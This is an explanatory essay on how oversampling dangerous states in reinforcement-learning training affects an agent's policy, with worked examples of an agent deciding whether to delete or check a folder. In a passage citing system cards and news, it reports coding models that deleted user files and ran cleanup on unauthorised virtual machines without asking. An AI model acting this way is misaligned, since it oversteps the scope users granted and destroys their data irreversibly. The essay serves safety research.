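# Why oversampling dangerous states changes a reinforcement-learning policy only where danger is ambiguous

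## The claim and an example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Developers use it to train game players, driving systems and the language models that now write code and manage files. Some situations an agent will meet are dangerous, and the worst tend to be rare, so developers often present them more frequently in training than they occur in use. This is called oversampling, or enrichment. An agent that met danger in one in five training episodes may treat ordinary work as if danger were that common. Whether it does depends mainly on whether it can tell a dangerous situation from a safe one.

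### How an agent learns from reward

Training consists of many episodes. In each one, the agent receives some information, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. In longer tasks, the agent repeats this cycle many times within an episode.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. The *observation* is what the agent sees, which may leave the state uncertain. For an agent that tidies up files, the state includes whether a backup exists on another machine, while the observation may be only a folder name and a list of contents. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to an action, or to probabilities of actions.

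The agent compares actions by their *action values*. The action value Q(s,a) is the average total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. The simplest learner is *tabular*, which means it stores a separate entry for every state and action. After each try, it moves the relevant entry a small part of the way, say a tenth, towards the reward it got. With rewards of 10, an entry that starts at 0 rises to 1 after the first try and 1.9 after the second. In a task with several steps, the target also includes the estimated value of the next state. The agent's policy is then to take the action with the highest entry in its current state, apart from occasional experiments with the others.

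Neural networks replace the table when there are too many states to list, and many algorithms adjust the policy directly without estimating action values. A common method for language models samples dozens of attempts at the same request, then raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. In either case, ordinary training optimizes the policy for high average reward over the training situations. The developer chooses those situations, so how often each one is sampled might affect the policy.

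### Why developers oversample danger

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyze why rare dangers are hard for self-driving cars to learn from. They note that collecting a single fatal crash at the human rate takes about a hundred million miles of driving. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its parameters. In their analysis, uneventful driving adds noise to that estimate and almost no information about safety. If a fraction ρ of the examples are safety-critical, then under their simplifying assumptions the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate built from the critical examples alone, which is at least a million times for one-in-a-million events. They proposed training on the rare events, near-misses as well as crashes, because the learner needs to see danger handled well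 to learn how to handle it. They also warned that a car that overestimates how often other road users behave dangerously will drive too cautiously.

Developers of coding agents have a similar problem with lost data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a plain instruction like "clean the folder" can hide operations that destroy files. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they worked. It therefore deliberately added such encounters to training, using a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

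Dangerous actions by AI agents are rare, but they do happen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, ran its cleanup on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. In simulations of the company's internal use, severe actions of this general kind were uncommon, though more frequent than with the previous model. A week after the card appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" of unexpected file deletions. Most commonly, the model had full access and no sandbox (an environment that limits what an agent can touch), tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user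 files when given full access* reported that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and that two developers had complained publicly of irreversible losses. A developer who trained a model only at the natural rate of such accidents would have to run an enormous number of harmless episodes for each useful one.

### A folder that may hold the only copy

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear a folder that may hold the only copy of some data. If the agent deletes at once, it earns 10 if the folder is safe and −90 if it is not. If it checks first, it looks for another copy, rescues the data if it finds none, and then clears the folder. Checking earns 8 either way, which is 2 less than deleting a safe folder at once, because the check takes time and effort.

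Let p be the probability of danger, given everything the agent has seen. The expected reward of deleting at once is

10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p.

Deleting has a higher expected reward than checking when 10 − 100p > 8, or p < 0.02. This 2% is the *action threshold*, the probability of danger above which the cautious action has the higher expected reward. It equals the reward given up by checking (2 points) divided by the size of the loss that checking prevents (100 points, from 10 to −90).

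Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, derive the same rule for language-model agents that carry out harmless requests in settings with a hidden hazard. On average, checking is worthwhile when its cost is at most p times the loss. The folder example is not far from their test tasks. In one task, the agent has to retire three old pricing tables, and one time in ten those tables hold the only copy of 1,126 prices that managers typed in by hand. In another, the pattern that selects outdated search indices can also match an index of 4,210 corrections by finance analysts that no other system holds.

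Their main argument is that the average is the wrong measure for rare, irreversible harm, because people dislike such losses more than an average reflects. Faced with a 10% chance of losing 1.5 points, a user who goes by the average would give up at most 0.15 points for a check, while the risk-averse user they model would give up as much as about 0.53. That user's threshold for the folder would be below 2%, but the agent's choice would still depend on whether the probability of danger is above or below that threshold.

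Finally, the example needs a *base rate*, the share of episodes that are dangerous before any evidence about the present one is seen. Suppose it is 0.5% in use, or one folder in 200, and 20% in the enriched training mix. At the natural rate, a batch of 32 training episodes contains no dangerous folder about 85% of the time. Enrichment is appealing because it reduces this to less than once in a thousand batches.

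### The same folder with and without a label

We can compare two versions of the task. In the first, each folder has a truthful label showing whether it is backed up or the only copy. In the second, the folders have no labels, and nothing else in the observation distinguishes them.

| What the agent sees | Danger rate | Delete at once | Check first | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: backed up | any | 10 | 8 | Delete |
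| Label: only copy | any | −90 | 8 | Check |
| No label | 0.5% | 9.5 | 8 | Delete |
| No label | 20% | −10 | 8 | Check |

With the label, the danger rate doesn't affect either comparison. Enrichment shows the agent the "only copy" label forty times as often, but the agent learns the same thing each time. The best policy's average score does drop, from 9.99 per folder in use to 9.6 in the enriched mix. A developer watching only the training score could mistake that drop for a worse policy, even though the agent is acting correctly on a harder set of folders.

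Without the label, a tabular learner has a single entry for deleting, which averages the rewards of 10 and −90 in the proportion they occur in training. The entry settles near 9.5 at the natural rate and near −10 at the enriched rate, so the best action changes from deleting to checking. An agent trained on the enriched mix therefore checks every folder in deployment and earns 8, when deleting would earn about 9.5 on average.

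The agent learned the right policy for a world in which one folder in five is dangerous. Some people would happily accept the result anyway, since per thousand folders the extra checks lower the total reward by a net 1,500 points but save about five folders of irreplaceable data. But anyone who wants every folder checked at a danger rate of 0.5% is in effect assigning a lost folder a reward of −390 or lower. It is cleaner to express that judgement by changing the reward, where it is at least visible.

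Dong and colleagues took care to avoid such an accidental shift. On two of their three benchmarks, they made 40% of training episodes risky, compared with 10% in use, so that every group of attempts would contain enough risk to learn from. They then weighted each risky episode by 0.25 and each safe one by 1.5, so that risky episodes again make up 10% of the mix the agent optimises.

### The claim

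Oversampling, in the sense meant here, changes how often the agent meets a state and leaves alone what happens there: the same action has the same consequences, with the same probabilities. The claim is that this does not change which action is best in any state, or the policy that the learner finally settles on, provided that

- the agent can see exactly which state it is in,
- it learns each state separately, so that an update on one leaves the others untouched, and
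- every relevant state keeps receiving enough updates to be learnt, a condition known as *coverage*.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) give the closest formal statement in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They studied curricula, which are training schedules that favour the situations from which the agent has most to learn. They were concerned that such training could make agents too pessimistic, like a car that crawls along in fair weather after too much practice on ice. Their result concerns hidden parameters of the environment, such as whether the road ahead is icy. If the agent's history of observations and actions fully determines these parameters, and the same parameter values can occur in training and in use, then changing how often each value occurs leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The change can alter the best action only after a history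 that leaves the parameters uncertain. This result describes the optimal policy, and showing that a tabular learner reaches it requires a separate convergence proof.

Ambiguity makes a policy change possible but not inevitable. Raising the share of dangerous unlabelled folders from 0.5% to 1.5% doesn't change the agent's choice, because both rates are below the 2% threshold. And if checking carried no penalty, it would be at least as good as deleting at any danger rate, so oversampling could never make it the worse choice. The policy changes only if the states the agent confuses call for different actions and the shift in frequency moves the probability of danger across the action threshold. Most real folders fall between the two versions above. A name like "old_backups" is a clue but doesn't settle whether the folder is dangerous, so the agent has to combine it with the base rate using Bayes'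 rule.

### Two senses of ambiguity

An agent can fail to tell danger from safety because it *lacks the information*. With the unlabelled folders, a dangerous folder and a safe one produce identical observations, so no model could tell them apart, however large it is or however much it reasons. Jiang and colleagues analyze this case.

An agent can also have the information and fail to draw the distinction. Suppose the label is a line in one of four hundred text files, and the agent runs on a small model that can represent only one rule for all folders named "archive". The model's *capacity*, the range of functions it can represent, is then too small to tell the two kinds of folder apart. It must choose one action for both, so the arithmetic is the same as if the label were missing, and the agent deletes at 0.5% and checks at 20%. Treating two different states as one is called *aliasing*,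 and here it happens inside the model instead of in the observation.

These two agents may behave identically, but they differ in whether a perfect reader of the same observation could have known that the folder was dangerous. If even a perfect reader would be unsure, a bigger model doesn't help, and the agent has to get the missing information, which the 2-point check provides. If a perfect reader would have known, more capacity or better training may let the model draw the distinction, and the danger rate would then stop mattering for those folders. Oversampling might even help the model learn what the "only copy" line means by showing it more often, though only if the observation contains that line.

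Large neural networks seldom merge two states completely, but they reuse internal features across many states. Training on folders marked "only copy" can therefore make a network somewhat more likely to check folders marked "backed up" too, even if it could treat the two differently.

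## Why frequency drops out when every state is visible and learnt separately

The labelled folder involves a single decision. In longer tasks, the frequency of danger still doesn't affect the value of any earlier choice, though this is less obvious because each action also affects which states come next. The equation that defines the best action values shows why.

### The Bellman optimality equation

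In a task of any length, the best action values satisfy

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)].

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s,a,s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states.

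The right-hand side describes what happens after the agent takes a in s. It has no term for how often the agent visits s, so every number in the equation stays the same if a developer starts forty times as many episodes there.

The equation also has only one solution, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to contraction. For example, if two tables of values differ by at most 10 in any entry, putting each into the right-hand side with γ = 0.9 gives results that differ by at most 9, because the rewards are the same in both cases. But a solution comes out of the right-hand side unchanged, so the gap between two solutions cannot shrink and must be zero.

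A developer can still change the solution by making danger more frequent *within* an episode. Suppose a user sometimes saves new work into a folder while the agent is clearing it. If a simulated user does this in 20% of episodes instead of 0.5%, the states before the save lead to danger more often. That changes the transition probabilities P, and locking the folder first may become the best action. OpenAI's simulated user, which makes conflicting edits while the model works, could have this effect if it makes them more often than real users do and the model can learn to expect them.

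Starting extra episodes just after the save avoids the problem. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues studied this kind of training in *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), using a simulator to restart the agent from states it has met before. They point out that in the tabular case the extra starts also help with the original task, because a policy is optimal from the usual starting point only if it is also optimal from the states it can reach from there.

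### One policy is best for every mix

Training maximises an average over episodes. Let w(s) be the share of episodes that start in state s, and V(s,π) the average total reward that policy π earns from there. The average is then

J(π) = Σ w(s) V(s,π).

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the objective in this form and recall Bellman and Dreyfus's 1959 theorem that a single policy π⋆ earns the maximum from every state. This policy takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) in each state. The agent can choose its action in each state independently, so doing well in one state never requires doing worse in another.

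For any policy π and any state s, V(s,π) ≤ V(s,π⋆). Multiplying both sides by the non-negative weight w(s) and summing over the states gives J(π) ≤ J(π⋆). This holds for any such weights, so π⋆ maximises the average whether 0.5% or 20% of folders are dangerous.

If all the weights are positive, every policy that maximises J must earn the maximum from every state. A shortfall in one state would lower the sum, and the other states could not make up for it because none can exceed its maximum. If a state had zero weight and no episode led to it, the agent could do anything there without affecting J, but coverage rules out such states.

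With the labelled folders there are two choices to make, and so four policies that always treat the same label in the same way. Their average rewards are:

| Policy | 0.5% dangerous | 20% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Delete if backed up, check if only copy | 9.99 | 9.6 |
| Delete every folder | 9.5 | −10 |
| Check every folder | 8 | 8 |
| Check if backed up, delete if only copy | 7.51 | −11.6 |

The first policy is best in both columns. In one column the second-best policy is to delete everything, and in the other it is to check everything. A model too small to tell the labels apart can't follow the first policy, so its best choice depends on the mix.

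*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes the state weighting as a way to allocate a model's limited resources, and concludes that the weighting "plays almost no role" if the model can represent the target policy perfectly in each state. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) makes the same point about value estimates stored in a table. These estimates are independent of one another, so there is no trade-off between states for the weights to affect.

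### Tabular Q-learning

An agent doesn't know P or R, so it has to learn the values from experience. Q-learning is the tabular method introduced earlier. After taking action a in state s, the agent moves that entry a fraction α of the way towards the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state it observed:

new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,a) + α × target.

All other entries stay as they were, so sampling frequency determines when an entry changes. It doesn't affect the value an entry settles at, because it doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes that follow when the agent takes action a in state s. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) shows this by numbering the visits to each state and action. Whether the first visit comes at step 3 or step 3,000, the probability that s′ follows is P(s′|s,a), and the same holds for every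 later visit.

The convergence theorem in *Reinforcement Learning* covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor and bounded rewards. The table converges to the best action values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes α for each entry have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the entry recover from any starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes random variation in the outcomes average out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions. The visits don't have to follow any particular pattern, as *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes.

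Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 labelled folders and chooses at random whether to delete or check each one. It deletes about 25 folders marked "only copy" at the natural rate and about 1,000 at the enriched rate. Each of these deletions earns −90. With a step size of 1/n, the entry for deleting them is the average of the rewards so far, which is −90 in both cases. The other three entries are also the same at both rates. Checking these folders has a value of 8, while deleting and checking the ones marked "backed up" have values of 10 and 8.

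Some forms of oversampling change the values the entries converge to, even when the state is fully visible. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) trained agents on stored transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. They replayed transitions most often when the target was furthest from the current estimate, so the selection depended on the outcome as well as the state.

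Suppose the deletion tool crashes at random on one in ten backed-up folders, and the agent earns 0 instead of 10 when it does. Deleting is still worth 9 on average, more than the 8 for checking. If the agent replays each crash five times as often as each success, the average it learns from falls to 9/1.4, or about 6.4, and it starts checking backed-up folders. Schaul and colleagues corrected for this by giving frequently replayed transitions proportionally smaller updates, but they phased the correction in gradually, reaching full strength only at the end of training. Tavakoli and colleagues didn't need the correction because they chose only the starting states and let the environment generate new outcomes each time.

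### Tabular policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the common *softmax* version, the agent keeps a score for each action in each state, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score. One update changes the score of action a in state s by

η × d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a).

Here η is the learning rate, d(s) is the state weighting, and π(a|s) is the current probability of the action. A(s,a) is the *advantage*, which is how much more the action earns than the policy's current average in that state. The weight d(s) is the same for every action in s, so it scales the whole update but can't turn an increase into a decrease.

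Take an agent that currently deletes half of all folders and checks the other half, whatever the label. On folders marked "only copy" it averages (−90 + 8)/2 = −41, so checking has an advantage of 49 and deleting has one of −49. On backed-up folders the average is 9, and the advantages are 1 for deleting and −1 for checking. With a learning rate of 1, the first update is:

| Label | Share of episodes | Change in score for deleting | Change in score for checking |
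|---|---|---|---|
| Only copy | 0.5% | −0.1225 | +0.1225 |
| Only copy | 20% | −4.9 | +4.9 |
| Backed up | 99.5% | +0.4975 | −0.4975 |
| Backed up | 80% | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Enrichment makes the update for "only copy" folders forty times as large and the update for backed-up folders about a fifth smaller, but it doesn't change the sign of either.

In longer tasks, the advantages depend on how well the agent currently acts in later states. An agent that hasn't yet learnt to rescue data may be right to avoid opening a risky folder. Since oversampling affects which skills the agent learns first, it can temporarily change which action looks best in an earlier state. We therefore need a proof that the agent still ends up with an optimal policy.

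### The theorem of Laroche and Tachet des Combes

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, provide one. They allowed the state weights to be anything at all and to change with every update t. Such updates need not follow the gradient of any objective, so the usual results about gradient ascent don't apply. They proved that convergence to the optimal values is guaranteed if and only if, for every state s,

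Σ ηₜ dₜ(s) = ∞,

where the sum runs over all updates. In other words, the total weight that each state receives must grow without limit. With a constant learning rate, a fixed share of 0.5% satisfies this condition just as a share of 20% does. So does a share that shrinks like 1/t, but one that shrinks like 1/t² does not.

The proof is simplest when the agent stores action probabilities instead of scores. Each update shifts probability towards actions that are better under the current policy, so the policy's value never falls in any state. Since rewards are bounded, the values can't rise without limit, so they converge.

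Suppose this limit is not optimal. Then in some state s, the best actions still beat the policy's average, and they beat the next-best action by some gap δ. Once the values are close enough to their limit, each update moves at least ηₜ dₜ(s) δ/4 of probability onto the best actions. If the weights ηₜ dₜ(s) sum to infinity, the total probability moved would also be infinite, but a probability can't exceed 1. The limit must therefore be optimal. The softmax version is harder to prove because very improbable actions get only tiny updates, so the proof has to show that the better actions don't become permanently improbable.

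A task with one state and two actions, which earn 1 and slightly less than 1, shows why the state's total weight must be infinite. If the total weight is finite and the two rewards are close enough, learning stops before the agent settles fully on the better action. With a total weight of 10 and rewards of 1 and 0.95, an agent that starts at 50% on the better action moves only 10 × 0.05/2, or 25 percentage points, and stays at 75%.

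A guarantee that covers every possible reward function therefore requires the condition, but a particular task may need much less. The rewards for an "only copy" folder differ by 98, so by the same arithmetic an agent that stores probabilities needs a total weight of about 0.01 to go from checking half of these folders to checking all of them.

An agent's own behaviour can reduce its coverage of the states. Laroche and Tachet des Combes tested a chain of states in which the agent can stop at any point for a small reward or continue to the end for a larger one. An agent that learns to stop early rarely visits the later states, so it hardly updates them. Updates weighted by the agent's own visits failed on a chain of 15 states even when stopping at once was worth only a tenth of the best result. When the researchers spread half of the weight evenly over all states, the agent quickly solved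 a chain of 25, even when stopping at once was worth 95% of the best result. The change in weighting helped the agent find the optimal policy, which was the same under both weightings.

The theorem assumes exact action values for the agent's current policy. Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that it also holds for values estimated from samples, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but they leave the formal proof for later work.

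Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, applied the theorem to a shortcut in widely used algorithms. In theory, the discount factor should give states that come up late in an episode less weight, but most implementations weight early and late states equally. They showed that, under standard assumptions about the task, these weights satisfy the coverage condition if every state has some chance of being the starting state. Tabular learners that use the shortcut therefore still reach the optimal value.

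### A penalty for departing from a reference policy

Language-model training often includes a penalty that keeps the new policy close to a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The state is the request plus everything written so far, including any tool output, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the actions the new policy π takes. It is zero only if the two policies are the same.

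In each state, the agent now maximises its average action value minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is no longer to always take the top action. It is

π⋆(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives an identity that proves this in one line. Solving the formula for Q(s,a) and substituting it into the objective turns the score of any policy π in state s into

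β log Z(s) − β KL(π‖π⋆).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π⋆. If we multiply each state's score by a positive weight and add the results, the total is still highest when π equals π⋆ in every state.

Suppose the reference policy deletes folders 90% of the time regardless of the label. With β = 10, the best policy checks 99.95% of the folders marked "only copy" and 8.3% of those marked "backed up". With β = 50, it checks only 44% of the "only copy" folders. These figures are the same at danger rates of 0.5% and 20%, so adding dangerous folders to the training data would not raise the 44%. To raise it, the developer would have to weaken the penalty, raise the loss for deleting an only copy, or start from a more careful reference policy.

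In tasks with several steps, Q(s,a) must also account for later penalties. *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives the optimum for this case and again finds a separate problem for each state, with the same exponential solution. In the Bellman equation, a smoothed maximum, β log Σ π_ref(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′,a′)/β), replaces the ordinary one, but nothing else changes and there is still no term for visit frequency. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), the equation returns to the ordinary one as β approaches zero, restricted to actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. An action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however often the agent visits the state.

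Zhang also proposes fitting the formula for π⋆ directly by least squares, using text from older versions of the model. Any mix of training examples leads to the same target policy if it covers every possible context and response and the model can represent that policy. If the model can't, the training objective can affect which policy it learns.

### The assumptions

The result that state frequency doesn't affect the optimal policy, or the policy values a tabular learner converges to, rests on five assumptions:

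- **Visible state.** The agent sees everything that bears on what happens next, or can work it out from its history.
- **Separate parameters.** The agent can choose its action probabilities in each state freely, and an update in one state leaves the stored entries for all others alone.
- **Coverage.** Every relevant state keeps receiving updates, with a total weight that grows without limit. An agent that learns from samples must also keep trying every action there.
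- **Unchanged transitions and rewards.** Oversampling changes only how often the agent starts from a state, not P or R. Replaying bad outcomes more often than good ones violates this, unless the developer corrects for it.
- **An objective that is an expected sum.** Each state contributes its weight times its own expected total reward, minus any penalty of fixed strength. An objective that looks only at the worst 5% of episodes doesn't have this form. With labels and a 20% danger rate, those episodes can all be "only copy" folders that score 8, so the agent gains nothing by deleting backed-up folders instead of checking them. At 0.5%, deleting them raises the objective from 8 to 9.8.

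## What frequency changes even when danger is visible

Sampling frequency can still matter when the agent sees exactly how dangerous its situation is. It determines how fast the agent learns about each state, so the policy may still be worse in rarely sampled states when training stops. Oversampling bad outcomes instead of dangerous states also changes the action values, but this is a form of ambiguity, because the agent is uncertain about what will happen next. The clearest exceptions to the claim are objectives defined across episodes, such as a limit on average harm or a focus on the worst few percent of episodes. Under these objectives, the best action in one visible state can depend on how common the other states are.

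### Speed and coverage

The convergence theorem shows where a tabular learner ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Agarwal and colleagues measure the difficulty with a *distribution mismatch coefficient*. Let μ(s) be the share of training episodes that start in state s. Let d(s) be the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that the best policy spends in s when episodes start as the developer expects them to in use. The coefficient is the largest value of

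d(s) / μ(s)

over all states. It is high if the best policy spends much of its time in a state where training rarely starts. For a simple form of gradient ascent on a table of action probabilities, they proved a bound on the number of updates needed for a given accuracy. The bound grows with the square of the coefficient.

Their guarantee holds for whichever starting states the developer cares about. If those are only the folders marked "only copy", the coefficient is 1/0.005 = 200 at the natural rate and 1/0.2 = 5 at the enriched rate. In a longer task with the same two coefficients, enrichment would cut the bound by a factor of 1,600. The actual speed-up is probably closer to 40, the factor by which enrichment enlarges each update for those folders. If the developer cares about the average over folders as they occur in use, enrichment raises the coefficient from 1 to 1.24, so this bound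 gives no reason to enrich.

A more exact calculation does give one. In a revised version of their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues worked out how quickly a softmax policy closes the gap to the best average reward late in training, assuming exact updates and a single best action in each state. After t updates the gap is about C/t. They compared updates weighted by discounted visits with the common shortcut of using undiscounted ones. The undiscounted version multiplies C by

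(1/|S|) Σ d_γ(s)/d(s),

where |S| is the number of states, and d_γ(s) and d(s) are the best policy's shares of discounted and undiscounted visits. A result below 1 means that the mismatch speeds up learning. In two small test problems, they varied the starting states to put this number on either side of 1, and the measured errors approached the predicted values both times.

Wang and colleagues did not study deliberate oversampling, so applying their formula to it is an inference. In the labelled folder task, however, the same calculation goes through with each label's share in use as the numerator and its share in training as the denominator. For the 20% mix it gives

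½ (0.005/0.2 + 0.995/0.8) ≈ 0.63.

Late in training, the enriched mix therefore leaves about 37% less error than the natural mix, even when averaged over folders as they occur in use. The error on "only copy" folders is forty times smaller, and the error on backed-up folders is about a quarter larger. The average gain is greatest when 6.6% of training folders are dangerous and disappears at 50%. Any further enrichment slows learning.

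In long tasks coverage matters much more, because the agent may hardly ever reach the states it needs to learn about. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of 1,002 states with a reward only at the far end. If the agent picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in each state, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy is far from optimal. Starting some episodes near the end would solve the problem. In theory, natural policy gradient would too, since it cancels out the state weighting and its guarantee doesn't depend on the mismatch coefficient. But that guarantee assumes exact gradients, and an agent that learns from samples still has to visit a state to find out what its actions there are worth.

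The same problem appeared when Laroche and Tachet des Combes tested agents that had to learn the action values from experience, whereas agents in the runs described earlier were given the exact values. The chain had 10 states, and stopping at once earned 80% of the best result. Agents that updated only on their own visits failed, even with a bonus for keeping their actions varied, except for one with a large bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Every version of the researchers' own method, which uses a separate policy just to explore, solved the task. The fastest version took half of its updates from the exploring policy's visits.

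They also found that on hard chains, an agent could satisfy the coverage condition and still take unreasonably long, so they recommend giving every state a fixed minimum share of the updates. But on randomly generated tasks, where every state was easy to reach, spreading all of the weight evenly over the states slowed training.

Schaul and colleagues built a more extreme example, the "Blind Cliffwalk". A single wrong action ends the episode, and only n right actions in a row earn a reward, so random behaviour succeeds once in 2ⁿ attempts. The agent learned from a memory of many failures and one success. Replaying these experiences in a well-chosen order, instead of at random, reduced the number of updates it needed by orders of magnitude. Each action in a given state always had the same result, so the order affected only how fast the agent learned.

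When the number of training episodes is limited, oversampling can determine whether the agent learns about a visible danger at all. If one folder in a million is an only copy, a run of 100,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, the entry for deleting such a folder stays at its starting value. If the developer raises the share to 1%, a run of the same length contains about a thousand such folders.

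Too much enrichment can cause the opposite problem. If nearly all training folders are dangerous, an agent that starts by checking everything may not learn to delete the backed-up ones before training ends. It would look overcautious, but further training on the same mix would eventually correct this. Frequency changes how far the agent has progressed when training stops, but not the policy it is approaching.

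### Oversampling outcomes instead of states

Suppose the agent can see that a folder is backed up, but in 0.5% of cases the backup fails after the deletion and the data is lost. Nothing that exists when the agent decides distinguishes these cases from the rest. Checking now includes making a second copy, so it still earns 8. Deleting at once is worth

0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × (−90) = 9.5.

If the developer starts more episodes with such folders, backups still fail 0.5% of the time and the estimate stays at 9.5. But if the developer replays stored failures so often that they make up 20% of the deletions the agent learns from, the estimate settles at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, and the agent checks every backed-up folder.

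These are the same numbers as for the unlabelled folder, for the same reason. The agent has to use one value for deletions that end well and deletions that end badly, so that value depends on how often it learns from each. With the unlabelled folder, the agent couldn't tell which state it was in, and a label would have removed that ambiguity. Here the agent sees the whole state and stores a separate entry for it, but it still can't tell how a deletion will end. Outcome oversampling therefore changes the policy through this ambiguity about the future.

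*Importance weights* undo the shift. They multiply each update by the outcome's true frequency divided by its frequency in replay. A failure gets a weight of 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, and a success gets 0.995/0.8 ≈ 1.24. The weighted average is 0.8 × 1.24 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.025 × (−90), which is 9.5 again.

Prioritised experience replay, which replays surprising experiences more often, can produce this shift unintentionally, because a rare disaster remains surprising even when the agent has estimated its probability accurately. The method is attractive when harm is rare. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) used prioritised replay with importance weights so that its driving agent would learn from occasional spikes in measured risk, which was otherwise close to zero.

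Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, separate two things that the method does. It revisits some state–action pairs more than others, and within each pair it favours some outcomes over others. Suppose the memory holds n outcomes for a pair, with learning targets Tᵢ and priorities uᵢ that add up to U. An even draw gives each outcome a weight of 1/n, while prioritised replay without correction gives it uᵢ/U. The average target therefore shifts by

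Σ (uᵢ/U − 1/n) Tᵢ.

This is zero if all the priorities are equal, or if they are uncorrelated with the targets.

In one test, the agent chooses between a certain 2 points and a gamble that has a 1% chance of paying 100 points and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth 1 point on average. If replay frequency is proportional to the error raised to the power 0.6, a common setting, and there is no correction, the agent's estimate of the gamble's value settles at about 5.4, so it prefers the gamble.

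Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof compared prioritised replay with a version that uses priorities only to pick the state–action pair, then draws one of that pair's stored outcomes at random. Their version still replays some states more often, but it does not distort how often each outcome appears. With importance weights raised to the power 0.4, where 1 is full correction, ordinary prioritised replay averaged 0.95 points less over training than their version, which is almost the entire difference between the two actions. With full correction, the two methods performed about equally.

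They also tested rare losses in five simplified Atari games. During training, they subtracted 30 points from a random 2% of positive rewards and raised the others slightly to keep the average the same. In Freeway, the average score over training was 49 with ordinary random replay, 1.8 with prioritised replay and 39 with their corrected version of prioritised replay. Prioritised replay also did much worse than the other two in three more games, though not in Breakout. The corrected version did not clearly beat ordinary random replay in any of the five. These agents used neural networks and grouped similar screens together, so the games are not a tabular test.

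The correction is often incomplete. Many implementations divide the weights by the largest one in the batch to keep the updates small. This generally changes the expected update. With a batch size of one, every weight becomes 1, so there is no correction.

### A harm budget shared by all episodes

Instead of subtracting points for lost data, a developer may limit how often the agent loses it. The agent then maximises its average reward J_R(π) while keeping its average harm J_C(π) at or below a budget d. The usual method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises, is to maximise

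J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

Training adjusts the penalty multiplier λ, which is never negative, along with the policy. Each adjustment is proportional to J_C(π) − d, so λ rises while harm is over budget and falls while it is under (*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Sampling dangerous episodes more often raises the measured harm, which can raise λ. Since λ multiplies the harm from every action in every state, a higher λ may make the agent more cautious wherever an action carries some risk.

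Suppose deleting at once earns 10 and checking earns 8, whatever happens to the data. The labels are truthful, and the probability of losing the data is:

| Label | Delete at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Only copy | 100% | 5% |
| Backed up | 0.5% | 0% |

The 5% covers rescues that fail. If the budget is one loss per 100 folders, the best policy depends on the training mix:

| Share of only copies | λ | Backed-up folders deleted at once | Only copies deleted at once |
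|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | All | All |
| 10% | 2.1 | All | 0.5% |
| 20% | 400 or more | None | None |

At the natural rate, deleting everything loses 0.9975% of folders. This is just within budget, so the agent has no reason to act on the "only copy" label. At 20%, failed rescues alone use up the whole budget, so the agent can't also delete backed-up folders, each with a 0.5% risk of loss, without exceeding it. In use, the policy learned at 20% would lose one folder in 4,000, far fewer than the budget allows, but would give up 2 points per folder.

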